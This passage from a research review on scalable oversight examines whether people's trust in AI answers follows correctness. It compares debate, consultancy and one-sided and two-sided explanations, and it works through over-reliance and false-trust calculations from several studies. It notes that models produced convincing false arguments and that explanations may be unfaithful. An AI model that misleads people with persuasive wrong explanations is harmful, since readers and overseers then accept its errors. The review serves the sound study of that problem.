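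Elasky and colleagues avoided the objection by letting the proposer defend its own solution, an arrangement known as open consultancy. Debate still did better on three pairings, so forcing consultants to defend wrong answers cannot explain every gain over consultancy. For the larger Qwen pairing, they also report the judge's macro-F1 with the solution alone, which was 66.1%, compared with 69.2% after the proposer's defence and 83.3% after the proposer debated a critic.

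None of the table's experiments with people included an adviser that was free to choose its answer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested something close to one. People could chat with an unreliable assistant, with no opponent arguing against it, and they did substantially better than they did unaided and better than the assistant did alone. For the technician with the freezer, the useful comparison would be between an assistant that gives its best answer with a quotation from the manual and one that argues for both "four hours" and "24 hours". The first assistant would have to be wrong as often as real assistants are, and she would need as much time to check its quotation as she had for the two arguments.

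## Measuring whether trust follows correctness

Readers' accuracy alone does not show whether their trust is justified, because a reader who accepts nearly every answer can score the same as one who rejects too many. Ratings of how much readers trust the system do not show this either. If the system is wrong on a fifth of questions, readers who trust it completely will accept all of those errors.

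### Three rates

Suppose the technician from the freezer example asks a system 100 questions about laboratory equipment. The system answers 80 correctly, and she decides whether to accept each answer.

| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 72 | 8 |
| 20 wrong answers | 12 | 8 |

Three rates describe her decisions:

a = right answers accepted / all right answers = 72/80 = 90%

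w = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers = 12/20 = 60%

F = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted = 12/84 = 14%

The second rate, *w*, is over-reliance, and the third, *F*, is false trust. If the system is right on a share *r* of questions, then

F = (1 − r)w / (ra + (1 − r)w),

and the share of answers that she judges correctly is

ra + (1 − r)(1 − w).

False trust depends on the system as well as the reader. If the technician kept the same habits with a system that was right half the time, her false trust would rise from 14% to 40%. Comparing false trust between experiments is therefore misleading unless their systems were equally accurate. False trust can fall while over-reliance rises, if readers accept many more right answers and only a few more wrong ones.

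The gap *a* − *w* measures how well trust follows correctness. It is 30 points for the technician and would be zero for anyone who accepted right and wrong answers equally often. When a test contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy is (1 + *a* − *w*)/2, so accuracy and the gap can each be calculated from the other.

Many experiments ask readers for their own answer, not whether they accept the system's. For example, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) measures over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants' answers matched. This measure also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. A group that answers without the system's help shows how common such mistakes are.

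### One-sided explanations and sources

Kim and colleagues found that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Bansal, Wu and colleagues had already reported the same result in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

Kim and colleagues measured the size of the effect with a language model. Participants answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions with help from a fictional system called Theta, which was right on half of them. The false trust values in the table below are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formula above.

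| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 51.4% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 49.0% |

Without sources, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. False trust fell slightly even though over-reliance rose, so anyone who looked only at false trust would have missed the harm. Reading an explanation for a wrong answer also raised participants' confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale.

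The negative gaps come from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wrote 32 questions and kept the 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Many participants would have believed the wrong answers anyway, so 78.2% overstates how much Theta misled them.

Sources without an explanation reduced over-reliance by 10 points, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people clicked, they were right on 37.0% of the questions that Theta got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but didn't open them. Part of this difference may reflect who chose to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of the links that language models supply.

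People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). For example, Theta's explanation that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so something else about those three questions could account for some of the difference.

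### Arguments for true and false

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested two-sided explanations directly. They used 200 claims that crowdworkers had written from Wikipedia to fool other people. Half were true, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Eighty participants, 16 in each of five conditions, judged 20 claims apiece as true or false, with no time limit.

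One group saw only the claim, and another saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. A third read a one-sided explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from those passages, giving a verdict on the claim and the reasons for it. A fourth read two explanations side by side, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

GPT-3.5's one-sided explanations reached the right verdict on 78.0% of the claims. Si and colleagues divided every group's answers according to whether the one-sided explanation for that claim was right:

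| What readers saw | Readers' accuracy when the one-sided explanation was right | Readers' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Replacing the one-sided explanation with the two-sided one raised readers' accuracy by 21 points where GPT-3.5 had been wrong (p = 0.009) and lowered it by 14 points where it had been right (p = 0.008). Because each claim has only two possible verdicts, 35% accuracy means that readers agreed with the wrong explanation 65% of the time. Readers therefore agreed with right verdicts more often than with wrong ones by 22 points with one-sided explanations, 29 points with two-sided ones, and 33 points with passages alone.

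Trust followed correctness somewhat better when readers saw both sides, but 56% is not far above guessing. On the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, the second argument seems mainly to have stopped readers from being misled, without making the truth easy to see. These claims may also have been harder, since even readers with the passages reached only 54%.

Participants explained their decisions in their own words. With two-sided explanations, 41.8% of the reasons were about which side was more convincing. In another 26.9%, participants noticed that both sides supported the same verdict, even though GPT-3.5 had been instructed to argue for opposite ones. For example, both explanations of a claim about a sled from *Citizen Kane* included the fact that more than one sled existed, which made the claim false.

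This clue, like a difference in writing style, could disappear once training makes the model better at defending false answers. The benefit in this experiment might therefore be smaller with a newer model or one trained on paired explanations.

Some of GPT-3.5's false arguments were convincing. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins, with 2,326. The argument for the claim repeated this rank and attributed it to Wikipedia, while the argument against it correctly ranked him fifth. A reader with only these two texts cannot tell which rank is correct, but the right passage would show which is correct. Si and colleagues did not test two-sided explanations together with the passages, which would have been closer to the snippets and arguments that Parrish and colleagues used.

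One-sided explanations saved readers time with nearly the same overall accuracy. Readers spent about one minute per claim with the explanations and were 74% accurate, compared with two and a half minutes and 73% with the passages. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones.

### The break-even point

Whether two-sided explanations raise accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong. If readers kept the accuracy rates that Si and colleagues measured, one-sided explanations would be better when

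0.87r + 0.35(1 − r) > 0.73r + 0.56(1 − r).

This simplifies to 0.14r > 0.21(1 − r), or r > 0.60. One-sided explanations would therefore give higher accuracy whenever the system was right more than 60% of the time. At 78%, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 in the experiment, the expected results are

One-sided: 0.78 × 87% + 0.22 × 35% = 75.6%

Two-sided: 0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 56% = 69.3%.

The break-even point is imprecise because each group had only 16 people. Given the spread between participants, it could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%, assuming the two differences vary independently. The rates would probably also change with the system, since people who had learned that a system was right 95% of the time would be likely to trust it more, with either kind of explanation.

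A reader who always adopted GPT-3.5's verdict would have been right on 78% of claims, more than the 75.6% expected with one-sided explanations. Judged by accuracy alone, these readers would have done best to ignore the explanations. But accuracy counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If the technician rejects a correct "four hours", she has to check the manual or wait a day, whereas accepting it when it is wrong could ruin the freezer.

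Let the cost of rejecting a right answer be 1 and the cost of accepting a wrong one be *c*. For one-sided explanations, the expected cost per 100 answers is

100 × [0.13r + 0.65c(1 − r)],

because readers rejected 13% of right verdicts and accepted 65% of wrong ones. The same calculation for the other conditions, with *r* at 0.78, gives:

| Reader's approach | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
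| Accept every verdict | 22.0 | 44.0 | 110.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 24.4 | 38.7 | 81.6 |
| Two-sided explanation | 30.7 | 40.4 | 69.5 |
| Passages | 26.5 | 36.6 | 67.0 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 22.7 | 35.2 | 72.8 |

Two-sided explanations lead to less overall harm than one-sided ones when accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If the system were right 95% of the time, that threshold would rise to about 13. Passages do slightly better than two-sided explanations at all three ratios in the table, although the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The calculation also leaves out the reader's time, which would count against passages.

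### Arguments for and against examination answers

Palod and colleagues gave readers harder problems, taken from the mathematics, physics and chemistry papers of a competitive entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Parrish and colleagues expected paired explanations to be most useful to readers like these.

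The answers came from DeepSeek-R1. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Participants earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgement. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the rest were drawn at random from a larger set.

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** the problem and DeepSeek-R1's answer.
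- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering.
- **Summary:** a shorter version of the trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided explanation:** up to 250 words by another model, DeepSeek-V3, on why the answer was correct.
- **Two-sided explanation:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect, also by DeepSeek-V3.

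This two-sided explanation differs from a pair of arguments for competing options because the case against an answer doesn't have to defend another one. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of ½ or getting a sign wrong, but didn't identify any in the solution. A careful reader might take such a vague objection as a sign that the answer was right, but a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics might only become more doubtful.

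| Condition | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap, in points | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% | 57.5% |
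| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% | 60.5% |

The accuracy figures are from the appendix because those agree with the acceptance rates. The main text gives slightly different ones, including 60.4% for traces and 60.4% for two-sided explanations.

People who read two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. They accepted 11 points fewer wrong answers than people who read one-sided explanations, but also 6 points fewer right ones. At these rates, one-sided explanations would give higher accuracy if the system were right more than 64% of the time. Si and colleagues' experiment showed a trade-off in the same direction, with a similar break-even point.

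### Whether only two-sided explanations helped

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their further conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning traces produced the same accuracy and a gap of 21.0 points, against 20.8 for two-sided explanations. Traces led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, but did not make them worse at telling the two apart.

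Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing a summary led people to accept more right answers (66.0% instead of 60.4%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0% instead of 54.2%). Two-sided explanations also did both, but they were not alone in this, despite the paper's claim. Traces technically did both too, though they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by only 0.2 points. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, so traces and one-sided explanations did not increase it, although the paper's introduction claims they did.

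Another of their measures seems to contain an error. To give more weight to avoiding wrong acceptances, they calculate

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R),

where *P* is the share of accepted answers that are right, or one minus false trust, and *R* is the share of right answers accepted. They report 0.606 for two-sided explanations, the highest value in the table, and 0.589 for traces. But the values of *P* and *R* they give for traces, 57.9% and 76.0%, produce 0.608. The two conditions are effectively tied on this measure as well.

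The appendix compares two-sided explanations with each of the other conditions, using a model that allows for differences between people and between problems. The p-values are:

| Two-sided explanation compared with | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.032 | 0.156 | 0.112 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.464 | 0.017 | 0.114 |
| Summary | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.702 |
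| Reasoning trace | 0.933 | 0.139 | 0.072 |

Two differences are significant at the 5% level. Two-sided explanations gave higher accuracy than the answer alone, and they led people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided explanations did. Neither result would remain significant after a Holm correction for the four comparisons in its column. The simple difference in accuracy between two-sided explanations and the answer alone is 7.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero.

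The evidence therefore favours two-sided over one-sided explanations for keeping people from accepting wrong answers, especially since Si and colleagues found the same thing with different questions. It does not favour two-sided explanations over reasoning traces or summaries. The experiment was also too small to show that the three are equally good, because it could not rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

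### Familiarity and perceived helpfulness

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table gives accuracy followed by false trust.

| Condition | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0%, 29.2% | 47.4%, 51.0% | 46.7%, 54.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9%, 33.3% | 61.0%, 37.3% | 51.2%, 53.6% |
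| Two-sided explanation | 61.5%, 28.6% | 64.0%, 35.7% | 56.7%, 45.9% |
| Summary | 79.2%, 21.4% | 51.8%, 44.9% | 57.0%, 48.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6%, 33.3% | 61.7%, 41.3% | 58.9%, 43.9% |

Two-sided explanations did best in the middle group, whose members perhaps knew enough to weigh the two cases but not enough to decide without help. Among people who could not solve the problem, accuracy was highest and false trust lowest with traces. People who thought they knew the solution were less accurate with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone. An unnecessary case against a right answer might have made them doubt what they knew, but this group made few judgements, and 61.5% could be as few as 8 out of 13.

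Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They called 83.0% of one-sided explanations helpful, 72.4% of two-sided ones, 64.0% of summaries and 56.5% of traces. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards and had no part in producing the answers. The traces came from the model that gave the answers, although they may not be faithful.

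These ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation improves judgement. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but the share they judged correctly was lower when they found it helpful (55.8% compared with 66.7%). With one-sided and two-sided explanations, by contrast, accuracy was higher when people found the explanation helpful. A developer who picked the format that users liked best would have chosen the one-sided explanation, which had the highest rate of wrong acceptances.

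### Contrasting the answer with the reader's likely choice

An explanation can address a second answer without defending it in full. Buçinca and colleagues built explanations that compare the system's choice with the one a person would probably have made. To predict the person's choice, they collected decisions from people working alone and trained a simple model on them. GPT-4 then described how the two choices differed.

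The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants more muscle and flexibility. According to the explanation, many people would choose resistance training for her, which may build more muscle, but the system suggested Pilates because it does more for flexibility. An ordinary one-sided explanation listed every reason for Pilates and did not mention resistance training.

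The main aim was to teach people to make better decisions by themselves. After 14 decisions with or without help, the 628 participants made five more alone. The table gives their accuracy on those five, adjusted for their scores on a test beforehand.

| Help during the 14 decisions | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
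| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted choice than from one-sided explanations (p = 0.02), and their decisions were no less accurate while they had assistance. The choice of alternative may also matter, although a predicted choice had only a marginally significant advantage over a random one. For paired explanations, this supports using a distractor that tempts real readers, as Parrish and colleagues did. In the freezer example, a technician inclined toward four hours would learn more from an explanation of why that rule does not apply than from a comparison with a figure nobody would choose.

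But learning is a different outcome from justified trust. The contrast always favoured the system's choice, so it gave no independent case for the alternative. In the four of 14 decisions where the system was wrong, the alternative was wrong too. A reader who recognised that the argument was flawed would still have had to find the correct exercise among the other five. Any system that shows only two options has this problem if neither is correct. The tests with QuALITY avoided it by always including the right answer.

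Showing two options without arguing for either may also help. Buçinca and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that showing a system's two most likely answers can reduce over-reliance in some situations. An experiment on paired explanations should therefore include a condition with both options and no arguments, to measure how much the arguments add.

### Measuring trust in a new system

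A developer who wants to know whether paired explanations produce justified trust could proceed as follows.

1. **Collect real answers.** Run the system on questions from its intended users, and have someone with the source text and enough expertise mark each answer right or wrong. Record the system's accuracy, *r*. Include more wrong answers in the test than would occur in use, because a good system makes too few errors to measure over-reliance otherwise.

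2. **Assign readers at random.** Compare the answer alone, a one-sided explanation, quotations for both options, and paired explanations with the same quotations. Either show the system's answer in all of these conditions or in none, since readers may follow a verdict wherever they see one. Have another group answer the questions without the system, to find out which mistakes people make anyway.

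3. **Record decisions.** Ask whether the reader would act on the answer, reject it or check it first, and note how long the decision takes. Ratings of trust and helpfulness can go in a separate questionnaire but shouldn't replace the decisions.

4. **Test enough people.** Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 58% to 48% with 80% probability takes about 390 judgements of wrong answers in each condition. If each reader sees four wrong answers, that is nearly 100 readers per condition, and more if some readers are much more trusting than others. Palod and colleagues had 25.

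5. **Recalculate for actual use.** Report *a* and *w* separately, with their margins of error, then put them into the formulas above with the system's real accuracy. Using the rates from the examination experiment, false trust with two-sided explanations would fall from 41% to 7% if the system were right 90% of the time instead of 50%, although readers would accept just as many of its errors as before.

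6. **Set the cost of errors beforehand.** Decide how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, and compare the conditions at that cost. If the developer chooses the figure after seeing the results, almost any format can be made to look best.

7. **Test again after regular use.** Let some readers work with the system for several weeks and learn which answers were wrong, then repeat the measurements on new questions. First impressions may not last: some of the 2022 crowdworkers stopped reading the arguments once they had found them misleading.
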